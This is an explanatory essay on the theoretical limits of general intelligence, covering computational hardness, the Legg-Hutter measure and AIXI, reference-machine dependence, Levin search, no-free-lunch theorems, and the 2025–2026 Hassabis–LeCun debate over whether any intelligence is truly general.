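Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It shows that for any reasonable limit t(n) on the number of steps, where n is the length of the question, there is a yes-or-no problem that no program solves within the limit but some program solves in slightly more time. The proof adds a time limit to the argument used for the halting problem. The problem is to give the opposite of whatever a program answers within t(n) steps when run on its own text. Any program that always finished within the limit would give the wrong answer when asked about itself.

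Some familiar games are provably this hard. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to decide who can force a win in chess, generalised to an n by n board, grows exponentially with some power of n. They showed how to translate any problem solvable in exponential time into a chess position. A fast program for generalised chess would therefore solve all those problems quickly, which the hierarchy theorem rules out.

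Yampolskiy (2011), in *Efficiency Theory*, defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms more efficient than trying every possibility. He argues that intelligence would have an upper limit if mathematicians proved that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm, the open question known as P versus NP. The hierarchy theorem already proves that there are no efficient algorithms for harder problems such as generalised chess. This means that even the best designer can't find one for those problems, but it doesn't limit how well a designer can do on others.

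The hierarchy theorem also has a loophole. It concerns questions of ever greater length, so a program can still answer every question of a fixed length by looking it up in a stored table. Physical limits rule out such a table even for short questions. There are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, different questions of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text. A table with one yes or no for each would take about as many bits as Lloyd estimates for all the matter in the universe.

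A short program can replace a table that has a simple pattern, but by the counting argument almost every possible table has no description much shorter than itself. A typical table for 310-bit questions would need about two thousand times Lloyd's 10^90 bits, so no physical system could give all its answers. If gravity can store information, the same is true for questions of a little over 400 bits.

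Whatever the exact figures, any finite memory is too small for questions above some length. This result is stronger than the one from program length because even a specialist cannot exist for these tasks. But these tables have almost no pattern, so failure on them is weak evidence against general intelligence, as with coin tosses.

### What the limits mean for an agent

A better test for a general agent is a search with no clues. Suppose a lock has a random combination of n bits and gives no information after a wrong attempt except that the attempt was wrong. For each combination, some simple device opens the lock at once because it has that combination built in. An agent meant to open all such locks has to try up to 2^n combinations. If each attempt takes one operation, these are the longest combinations that different machines could be sure of finding:

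| Machine | Operations | Longest combination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts of present chips, for a year | 6 × 10^24 | 82 bits |
| 20 watts at one Landauer erasure per attempt, for a year | 2 × 10^29 | 97 bits |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, for a year | 3 × 10^47 | 157 bits |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's maximum speed, for a year | 2 × 10^58 | 193 bits |
| The universe, over its whole history | 10^120 | 398 bits |

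The universe, used as a computer, could handle less than five times as many bits as the 20 watts of chips, because each extra bit doubles the work. Better hardware therefore hardly helps with tasks like this, and the agent depends heavily on what it already knows.

Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) applies the same calculation to learning. He considers an agent that looks for the program behind its data by dividing its time among all possible programs, halving a program's share for every extra bit of length. To find a program of H bits, the agent needs up to about 2^(H+1) times that program's running time. If the agent has Lloyd's 10^120 operations and the program runs in a single step, the search is guaranteed to succeed only if H is below about 398.

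This limit applies to one way of searching. A learner can learn the repeated billion-bit block from earlier sections by copying it, although the program for that sequence is about a billion bits long. Likewise, an agent could open a lock with a thousand-bit combination in at most two thousand attempts if the lock clicked after each correct bit. Özkural takes his result to show the importance of incremental learning, in which an agent builds on what it has already learned.

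Most of what people can do must depend on clues of this kind, since a brain does it on about 20 watts. We can therefore infer very little from the physical limits about whether a machine could be as broad as a human. The limits also allow computers far more powerful than today's. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10^21 operations per second, and Lloyd's figure for one kilogram of ordinary matter is 10^19 times higher. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, so engineering limits may stop progress long before physical ones do.

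A problem can be provably hard even if most cases of it are easy. The proofs for generalised chess concern the worst case, so they guarantee only that every correct program is slow on some positions. For example, a problem could have the answer no for every question except those that begin with a hundred 1s, where the answer depends on a generalised chess position described in the rest of the question. This problem still takes exponential time in the worst case, but a program that always answers no is wrong on at most one question in 10^30.

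Some problems are hard in typical cases too. The random lock is hard for nearly every combination, and modern encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in typical cases, though nobody has proved that they are. How much worst-case hardness matters to an agent depends on which cases it meets and whether it needs a perfect answer. Nobody has worked out perfect play from the opening position in ordinary chess, but programs have beaten the best human players for decades.

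## The view that generality comes in degrees

Every finite agent fails at some tasks, but some can do far more than others. Some researchers therefore treat generality as a scale whose top, total generality, no real system reaches. Goertzel assumes such a scale when he writes of "varying degrees of limited generality." To rank agents on it, researchers have to combine each agent's results on many tasks into one number, which means deciding how much each task counts.

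### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over environments μ. An environment receives each of the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward. The rewards encode the goal, so the formula needs no separate term for goals. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. This includes games of chance such as tossing a fair coin, where a program can compute the probability of heads even though it can't predict the outcome.

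V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. If they had instead discounted later rewards by, for example, 5% per step, the agent would have no reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for the environment, as in Solomonoff's predictor. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

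Legg and Hutter use the measure to rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. A higher-ranked agent keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation. It still fails in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent changes its action, because the table doesn't include its previous action. An agent that records the last two steps succeeds there and ranks higher, and one that also plans two rewards ahead ranks higher still.

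Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the simple table-keeper because it can only play chess. If a chess environment takes 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play in it adds less than 10^−300 to the score. Legg and Hutter leave open where humans would rank, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI gets the highest possible score because an agent's score is its expected reward averaged over environments with their original weights, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this average. At each step, it multiplies each environment's original weight by the probability that the environment would have produced everything observed so far. It uses the updated weights to calculate the total future reward expected from each available action, assuming it also chooses well later, and takes the action with the highest total.

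No program can implement AIXI, because AIXI's weights depend on K, which is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter add that the calculation would be infeasible even if K were known. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are about 10^30 ways the next 50 steps could go.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that programs can nevertheless come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score on a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. A program can store AIXI's choices for the first k steps in a table and act arbitrarily afterwards. The longer the table, the less the remaining rewards matter. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, a table covering 300 steps brings the program within 0.05 of AIXI's score. But even with only two possible responses per step, that table has about 2 × 10^90 entries, which is roughly Lloyd's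 estimate of the number of bits in the universe. A shorter program may do as well, but nobody has a general method for finding one.

Even AIXI isn't fully general. Like the bit predictor, it has to make its first choice without any evidence, and the choice that brings full reward forever in one environment brings nothing in another, so every agent scores below 1. Leike and Hutter also cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that in some computable environments AIXI never learns to act optimally. The top of this scale is the best possible average, so an agent can reach it and still fail at some tasks.

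### Goertzel's measures

The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula don't depend on how often anyone on Earth encounters a given environment. Hibbard remarks in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of our world. Google's driving software would drive far better, though it would be worse than AIXI at things unrelated to driving.

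Goertzel changed the weights. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, already defined intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. The formal measures come from Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, and his 2021 review restates them. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × V

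where the sum runs over environments μ, goals g and periods of time. The weight ν(μ) reflects how much an environment matters, and γ(g, μ) how much a goal matters in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of that length and 0 if it doesn't, so that nobody judges a chess player on one second of play. V is the reward the agent can expect for that goal in that period. Anyone who uses the formula has to supply ν and γ, and can choose them to match the conditions in which an agent will work.

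A second measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", divides the reward for each goal by the resources the agent uses to achieve it, with memory, time and energy combined into one number. This can strongly favour agents that use few resources. An agent that earns a reward of 0.1 using one unit of resources scores 0.1, while an agent that earns 0.9 using a thousand units scores only 0.0009. Goertzel mentions an alternative that would avoid this, which is to treat low resource use as a separate objective and balance it against the others.

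Goertzel measures breadth separately. He takes the agent's reward per unit of resources in each context (an environment, a goal and a period) and multiplies it by the context's weight. He then rescales the results to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is high when the agent's success is spread over many contexts and zero when it is all in one. With eight equally weighted contexts and equal resource use, an agent that earns the same reward in all eight has a breadth of 3 bits, the maximum.

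The rescaling removes how good the agent is, so an agent that earns 0.1 everywhere is as broad as one that earns 0.9 everywhere. An improvement can also make an agent narrower. If an agent that earns 0.5 in all eight contexts improves to 1 in one of them, its breadth falls from 3 bits to about 2.95, although it can still do everything it could before. Breadth in this sense is therefore informative only alongside a measure of performance.

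### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The main objection to Legg and Hutter's ranking is that it depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter reply with the invariance theorem and add that its constant is small for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of 2, so changing K by c bits multiplies or divides a weight by 2^c. A constant of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

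A difference of two bits can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose environment A pays an agent for repeating its last action and environment B pays it for changing its action. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B. Agent 2 earns 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B. On machine U, the shortest program for A has 3 bits and the shortest for B has 5. Machine V has a built-in instruction for detecting change, and the lengths are the other way round. Counting only these two environments, the scores are:

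| Machine | Weight of A | Weight of B | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| V | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.113 |

Agent 1 ranks higher on U and Agent 2 ranks higher on V, although neither agent has changed.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how to build a universal machine on which a single environment determines nearly all of an agent's score. The one-bit program 1 runs the chosen environment. Programs that begin with between one and n zeros followed by a 1 never stop. If a program begins with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the remaining bits as an ordinary universal machine would. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have a weight of less than 2^(−n). If n is 20, an agent's score is half of what it earns in the chosen environment, plus less than a millionth.

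For any two agents that don't act at random and don't always behave the same way, Leike and Hutter supply a suitable environment. It replays the first history to which the agents respond differently, then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and none for any other. A second environment can reward the second agent's choice in the same way. Running each environment on a machine of Hibbard's kind gives two machines that rank the agents in opposite orders. So if every universal machine is acceptable, the measure does not determine which of the two agents is more intelligent.

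### How a bad machine misleads AIXI

AIXI uses the same weights to choose its actions, so a badly chosen machine also makes it behave badly. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable way of acting, such as always doing nothing, some machine makes AIXI follow it as long as the expected reward for doing so stays above a tiny threshold.

Their construction gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. Suppose doing nothing earns a tiny reward of 0.01. While AIXI does nothing, this environment and the ordinary mixture of environments assign the same probabilities to its observations, so the punishing environment keeps about 99% of the weight. Any other action therefore has an expected reward of less than 0.01, which is worse than doing nothing. AIXI never tries another action, so it never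 finds out that the punishment isn't real.

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next bit whatever it guesses. Changing the machine may cause it to make more mistakes, but only a limited number. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. On a bad machine, AIXI can be worse than coin tossing at predicting bits, because it can get stuck with a rule that is right a third of the time. This can happen only if AIXI takes later rewards into account. If it counts only the next reward, it predicts well, because a threat of later punishment has no effect.

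More exploration helps. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever machine supplies its weights. But it has to try actions that it calculates are probably dangerous or will probably lose it a lot of reward. The optimum is also only the best performance still possible after its earlier actions, so the agent can approach this optimum even after entering a trap that allows almost no reward.

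Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which all agents score the same. For an agent that acts for m steps, every program on this machine begins with m bits that determine which of the agent's actions the environment will reverse. All the patterns of reversal have equal weight, so on average no action leads to better results than another. The shortest program on such a machine is longer than m bits, and they call this choice of machine unnatural.

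They conclude that the scores are entirely subjective. An AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another, and any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

### Attempts to fix the choice

Giving every environment equal weight might avoid the need to choose a machine. This is possible if the number of environments is finite, and Hibbard tries it with environments that have a fixed number of states. He proves that if no environment ever returns to an earlier state, all agents get the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards (one half if the rewards are 0 and 1). The proof matches each environment with others that differ only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent reaches that state at most once, so it cannot learn beforehand which of these environments it is in.

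Hibbard argues that our universe never returns to an earlier state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics. The equal weights cause the problem, because they make an environment's past useless as a guide to its future. Agents can differ in score only if the weights favour environments in which experience helps, and this is already an assumption about the world.

Hibbard therefore proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum is meant to stop a few very short programs from dominating the score. This excludes the machine he built to favour one environment, but the ranking still isn't neutral, because ordinary languages also differ in which programs are short, and someone has to choose the limits. Hibbard accepts this, and includes numerical operations because they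 bias the measure towards environments like our physical world.

Another proposal accepts only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. This limits how far the weights can shift, but Leike and Hutter object that one still has to choose the standard machine. Their own bad machines can also meet the requirement. When the tiny reward in their example is 0.01, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits on the bad machine. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the way of acting and the number 0.01, but it is still short if the way of acting is to do nothing.

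Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a standard machine by looking for a stable set of probabilities for all universal machines, based on how easily they imitate one another. He found that none exists. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) again reports that AIXI can have no invariance theorem and that restricting the machines only replaces one choice with another.

Physics might provide a reference machine that nobody has to choose. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) proposes the universe itself. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it, and the message's probability falls exponentially as that volume grows. Raatikainen had objected to algorithmic information theory on the grounds that renumbering programs can make anything simple. Özkural replies that useless built-in information makes a device larger,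 so the smallest device won't contain any. This is a good answer to the problem of machines with an arbitrary record wired in, because the wiring now counts as part of the complexity.

Özkural's proposal still leaves several choices open. He suggests energy, or energy multiplied by time, as alternatives to volume. A small device may use a lot of energy, so changing the measure could reverse the order of two environments, as happened with A and B. He must also choose how quickly probability falls as volume increases. He favours Planck units, in which one unit of volume is about 4 × 10^−105 cubic metres, and suggests a rate of 1 or perhaps less. At a rate of 1, making a device one cubic micrometre larger divides its probability by about e^(2 × 10^86), so the smallest devices would have almost all the weight. A lower rate avoids this, but the proposal doesn't determine which rate to use.

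The first paper is about prediction. *Ultimate Intelligence Part III* (Özkural, 2017) uses the same idea of volume to define a performance criterion for intelligent systems. Özkural concedes in the first paper that science has no complete description of computation at the lowest level of the universe. He also accepts that a learner needs prior knowledge to solve large-scale problems, and proposes storing it in a separate memory. Solomonoff had considered an objective machine of this kind and rejected it because it contained no prior knowledge. Once the memory is added, the results depend on what someone stores in it.

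One can also rank agents without weights or a reference machine. *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) counts one system as more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other does and some more. But if every computable environment counts as a task, Leike and Hutter's construction gives each of two differing agents a task that only it completes, so neither ranks above the other. The comparison can work for a smaller set of tasks, and the 2025 survey ties tasks to a particular body and environment. Even then, it leaves many pairs unranked, such as a chess program and a translation program that each do only one job.

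## The view that general does not mean universal

Some researchers accept that every agent fails at some tasks but don't see this as an objection to AGI, because "general" was never supposed to mean "good at everything". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended this position in December 2025 in a public argument with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta.

### The exchange of December 2025

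The debate began when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised. For example, he said, humans play chess badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

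Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said that a general system has an architecture that in theory "is capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and AI foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) are "approximate Turing Machines". He found it amazing that humans had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis in a post.

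According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely semantic and objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it can carry out any computation, but said it is very inefficient at most of them. He also argued that a brain can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote two months later, calls even approximate Turing completeness "far from an obvious fact".

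LeCun had explained that last argument years before, in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the eye sends the brain about a million bits at a time. To recognise a pattern, the brain needs a rule that gives yes or no for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. LeCun said the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of them.

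A rough count supports him. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates that the human brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse takes 100 bits to describe, enough to record the two neurons it joins and the strength of the connection, a complete description of the wiring is at most 3.2 × 10^16 bits long. Different wirings can therefore produce at most 2^(3.2 × 10^16) rules. Singling out one rule from all possible rules takes 2^1,000,000 bits, or about 10^301,030.

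But this doesn't show that brains are unusually specialised. Even a computer with Lloyd's 10^90 bits, made from all the matter in the universe, could represent almost none of the rules, because nearly all of them are patternless tables. LeCun's point about inefficiency is stronger because it also applies to tasks people care about.

### What a finite machine needs in order to run every program

A device with a fixed amount of memory is a finite-state machine, and no finite-state machine can run every program. Suppose a machine reads a string of bits, then reads a second string and has to decide whether the two match. With m bits of memory it has 2^m states, but there are 2^(m+1) strings of m + 1 bits, so two different first strings must leave it in the same state. If the second string matches one of these two, the machine will still give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers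 will be wrong. A brain on its own has this limit, and so does a language model that can take in only a fixed amount of text at once.

Turing's model of a computer, now called a Turing machine, avoids the limit with a paper tape that can always be made longer. The machine moves along the tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It can compare two strings of any length by going back and forth between them and crossing off symbols in pairs. Only the tape has to grow. The part that controls what the machine writes and where it moves has a fixed number of states, which can be very small. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its complete table of rules has at most 28 entries.

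Anyone who can follow 28 rules with a pencil can therefore run any program, given enough paper. Hassabis is right about this, and his word "approximate" allows for real paper running out. But a mechanical gadget that follows the 28 rules can do the same, so we learn very little about brains from this ability. Hassabis doesn't treat it as sufficient for AGI either. In January 2026, a month after calling foundation models approximate Turing machines, he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

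Chess shows how much patience matters. Suppose a chess program needs a billion operations to choose a move, which takes an ordinary processor about a second. A person working through the same program by hand, at one operation per second, would need 32 years for each move. In Hassabis's sense that person can play chess as well as the program, but they would lose on time in a tournament.

### Finding the program

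Running a program is also much easier than learning it. Hassabis's sentence is false if it means that one system can learn every computable sequence by observing it, as Legg's defeating sequences show. The sentence is true if "data" can include the finished program, but then the system is only running a program that someone else has learned.

In 1973, Leonid Levin proved a more interesting version that falls between these two. It concerns problems whose answers a program can check, such as factoring a large number, where the check is to multiply the proposed factors together. Levin described a single search method that solves every such problem and is slower than the best program for it by at most a constant factor, though that factor can be very large.

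The search works in rounds and divides its time among programs as Özkural's learner does. In round k, it runs every self-delimiting program of up to k bits for 2^(k−l) steps, where l is the program's length, and checks whatever the program outputs. The shares 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, so round k takes at most 2^k steps. Suppose a 10-bit program finds the answer and checks it in 1,000 steps. In round 20 it gets 2^10, or 1,024, steps, which is enough. All the rounds through round 20 take fewer than 2^21 steps, or about two million.

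If a program of l bits needs t steps, the search takes at most 4 × 2^l × t steps, apart from the overhead of switching between programs. The searcher doesn't need to know which program works, or even that there is a short one.

The factor 2^l depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. Suppose a 1,000-bit program could factor numbers far faster than any known method. Levin's search would already factor numbers of every size in at most 4 × 2^1,000 times as long as that program. A theorist who looks only at how running time grows with the size of the number would count the two as equally fast, even though 2^1,000 is about 10^301.

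The sequences Legg constructs to defeat predictors can't defeat this search, because it can check an answer before returning it, while a predictor must output each prediction before it receives the next symbol.

In 2002 Hutter published a method that brings the multiplying factor down to about 5. It looks for proofs that a program is correct and runs within a certain time, and switches to the fastest program it has found a proof for. Searching through proofs adds a fixed delay at the start, which grows exponentially with the length of the program and its proof. The delay stops mattering for large enough problems, but it is too long for the method to be practical.

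### AIXItl, a version for agents

Many tasks have no checker. An agent that has to act can't test an action and take it back, so it needs another way to choose among programs. Hutter's AIXItl, the computable variant of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the expected reward.

AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proved never to overstate their expected reward. Without this check, a useless program could be selected just by outputting the maximum estimate. To choose each action, AIXItl runs the remaining programs for up to t steps each and takes the action with the highest estimate. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs of at most l bits, so each decision takes about t × 2^l steps.

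Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any agent with length at most l and computation time at most t per cycle, but the result compares agents only by estimates of reward that can be proved sound. It doesn't cover an agent that performs very well but has no short enough proof that its estimates are sound. AIXItl also needs about 2^l times as much computation as the agents it matches, so it exceeds the time limit that defines their class.

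In an early mailing-list discussion, kept on Hutter's website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, participants disagreed about whether this mattered. One wrote that the work was more exciting in theory than in practice because trying every other program first could make the constant factor enormous. Another estimated that the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AGI on silicon.

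The exponent would have to be very small. If each program gets a million steps and the agent has to decide once a second, a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second can run AIXItl with an l of about 40 bits, the length of five characters of text. That computer is faster than the 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second that a report from the funder Coefficient Giving tentatively estimates are needed to match a human brain's performance. The optimist could still be right if the reference machine already had most of what the agent needs built in, so that a few more bits were enough to specify the rest, but somebody would have to supply the built-in part.

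### What experience is worth

Levin's search has the same problem even with programs that are very short by ordinary standards. For a 100-bit program, the factor 2^100 is about 10^30. If the program solves its problem in a single step, the computer above needs about 40,000 years to find it. Finding an 80-bit program would take two weeks, and finding a 60-bit one about a second. If the 100-bit program runs for a million steps, the search takes 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

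The search is this slow because it treats all programs of the same length alike. A learner with some experience can give more time to programs that resemble ones that have worked before. If it divides its time according to probability, finding a program with probability P takes about 1/P times the program's own running time. If experience gives the 100-bit program a probability of one in a million, the learner needs about a million tries, which the computer finishes in a microsecond at a million steps per try.

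Such a large gain can come from modest knowledge. Suppose the 100-bit program is a chain of five 20-bit routines, and the learner already knows sixteen useful routines, including these five. It then has only 16^5, or about a million, possible chains to try. The learner could have found each routine separately in about a million tries, or all sixteen in about 17 million, which is still far fewer than the roughly 10^30 possible 100-bit programs.

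However, this assumes that the learner met sixteen easier tasks on which it could test the routines one at a time. If its surroundings reward only the finished chain, the learner must search for all 100 bits at once, as with the lock that gives no clues. How quickly an agent learns a task therefore depends partly on which tasks it has met before, and in what order.

Experience also can't make every task easy at the same time. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million or higher, while there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits. However much the learner has read, it can find at most a million programs within a million tries, and raising the probability of one lowers the probability of others. Hassabis accepted this specialisation as unavoidable in any finite system. But new experience can change which programs are easy to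 find, so an agent that keeps learning may cover far more tasks over its lifetime than it could at any one moment.

### When data is the limit

Finding the 100-bit program takes a great deal of computation but very little data. Solomonoff's ideal predictor makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence that such a program generates. Learning a patternless table takes little computation, since the learner only has to store the answers. But no answer gives any information about the others, so the learner has to see nearly all of them.

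An agent can collect enough data to learn a patternless table only if the table is small. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, LeCun repeated that humans are "extremely specialised". He put all public text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes and said that a child takes in roughly as much through the eyes in four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. That is about 8 × 10^14 bits. If each bit answered a different question from a patternless table, they would complete a table of 49-bit questions but not one of 50-bit questions, which has about 10^15 entries. The phrase "anything computable" also covers LeCun's rules for a million-bit input, since every finite table is computable, but no agent could collect "enough" data to learn a patternless one.

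Most tasks that people want to learn are neither hidden 100-bit programs nor patternless tables, and the length of a task's description can be a poor guide to how hard it is. LeCun gave a good example in his interview with Lex Fridman, though he was making a different point. In his thought experiment, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the million fibres into a random but fixed order. LeCun says the child would never see normally. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the cortex.

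Specifying the shuffle takes about 18.5 million bits, so trying every possible order is infeasible. But neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so their fibres tend to be active together. A program could record the signals while the eye looks at a few thousand scenes, compare all 500 billion pairs of fibres, and work out which fibres belong side by side. At 10^18 steps per second, the comparison takes well under a second. This would recover the picture, though possibly rotated or mirrored. A person who wrote this program would be general in Hassabis's sense, even though their visual cortex is as specialised as LeCun says.

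## The view that no intelligence is general

LeCun developed his side of the dispute with Hassabis in a February 2026 paper with Goldfeder and other colleagues. They argue that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way", that AI can be extremely useful without being general, and that researchers should stop aiming for AGI. They propose a new goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), measured by how fast a system learns new tasks.

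### Humans as specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and left them poor at much else. For computers, by contrast, chess is easy and walking is hard. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the best chess player ever, but it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. The researchers infer that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

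Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, had made a similar case at an AI safety workshop. He lists things that programs can do and unaided people can't, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing or telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. He also quotes a finding that people do much worse at planning a route through a set of points when the goal changes from the shortest route to the longest, and that even the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining point does better than they do. To prove that no human could learn a task, he suggests estimating how long it would take at human speed and checking whether that exceeds 120 years.

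These examples show that human abilities have large gaps, but also that people can find the gaps, often by building a machine that does better. Carlsen's opponent is a program that other people wrote, so whether humans are bad at chess depends on whether their tools count. Yampolskiy deals with this by specifying that he means humans without computers.

Goldfeder and colleagues think that nothing can be truly general, while Yampolskiy thinks that an AI could be. He defines a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. No program meets this definition if it is taken literally, because Legg's construction builds a sequence that defeats the program but that a specialist can predict. Yampolskiy also describes the range of an AGI as every *efficiently* learnable capability, which is easier to satisfy. If "efficiently" means within a fixed limit on program length and time,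 a larger agent can learn every sequence that is learnable within that limit.

### Three requirements for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition of the field's goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable. They find that each well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these requirements.

Critics call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can be strong in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to succeed everywhere. An agent with finite resources can still have a high score, or a higher one than its rivals.

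Goldfeder and colleagues call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because human abilities aren't general. They criticise the definitions of Hassabis, who described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", the AI researcher François Chollet, and Hendrycks and colleagues. Their objection works only if "general" means "universal", and in ordinary English it doesn't, since a general hospital doesn't treat every disease. They expect to be told that they are arguing about a word, and answer that the word matters because researchers who believe humans are general will aim only to imitate them, which they consider too narrow a goal.

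OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues say this definition can't be assessed, because a test would have to cover a set of tasks that keeps growing.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Their case against systems that can do "literally anything computable" rests on a 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready. It covers algorithms that search for a good value of an unknown function by testing one input at a time, without repeats. The function has finitely many inputs and possible values. Wolpert and Macready proved that if every possible function counts equally, all such algorithms are equally likely to produce any given list of results. So on average, no algorithm finds good values in fewer tests than any other.

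There are 2^3, or eight, functions that give yes or no for each of three inputs, A, B and C. An algorithm searching for a yes finds one on its first test for four of the eight functions, within two tests for six, and within three tests for seven. The eighth function gives no for all three inputs. The order in which the algorithm tests the inputs doesn't change these numbers.

Wolpert had published a similar theorem about learning from examples in 1996. Suppose a learner has seen a yes for A and a no for B. Two of the eight functions fit these answers, one with a yes for C and one with a no. Whatever the learner guesses for C, it is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three combinations of answers for A and B, so every rule for guessing C is right on exactly four of the eight functions.

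Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that with n inputs and k possible answers, k^(n−m) functions fit the first m observations. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of those functions return each possible answer. In their example, with 19 inputs and 19 possible answers, a function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, but of the about 288 quintillion functions that fit the three observations, only one in nineteen does.

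An AI can't escape these theorems by choosing among many algorithms, because its choice can depend only on what it has already seen. Yampolskiy suggests otherwise, but if the AI picks its rule after seeing A and B, it still has one guess about C for each pair of answers, and those guesses are still right on four functions out of eight.

The theorems support less than Goldfeder and colleagues need. They do imply that no algorithm is best for every problem, but infinite resources wouldn't change that, just as they wouldn't improve the bit predictor's first guess. The theorems don't favour specialists either. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would do no better than guesswork if we averaged its results over every possible way of assigning shapes to proteins. It does well because its assumptions suit the proteins that exist. A broad learner can also succeed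 if its assumptions suit many of the tasks that exist.

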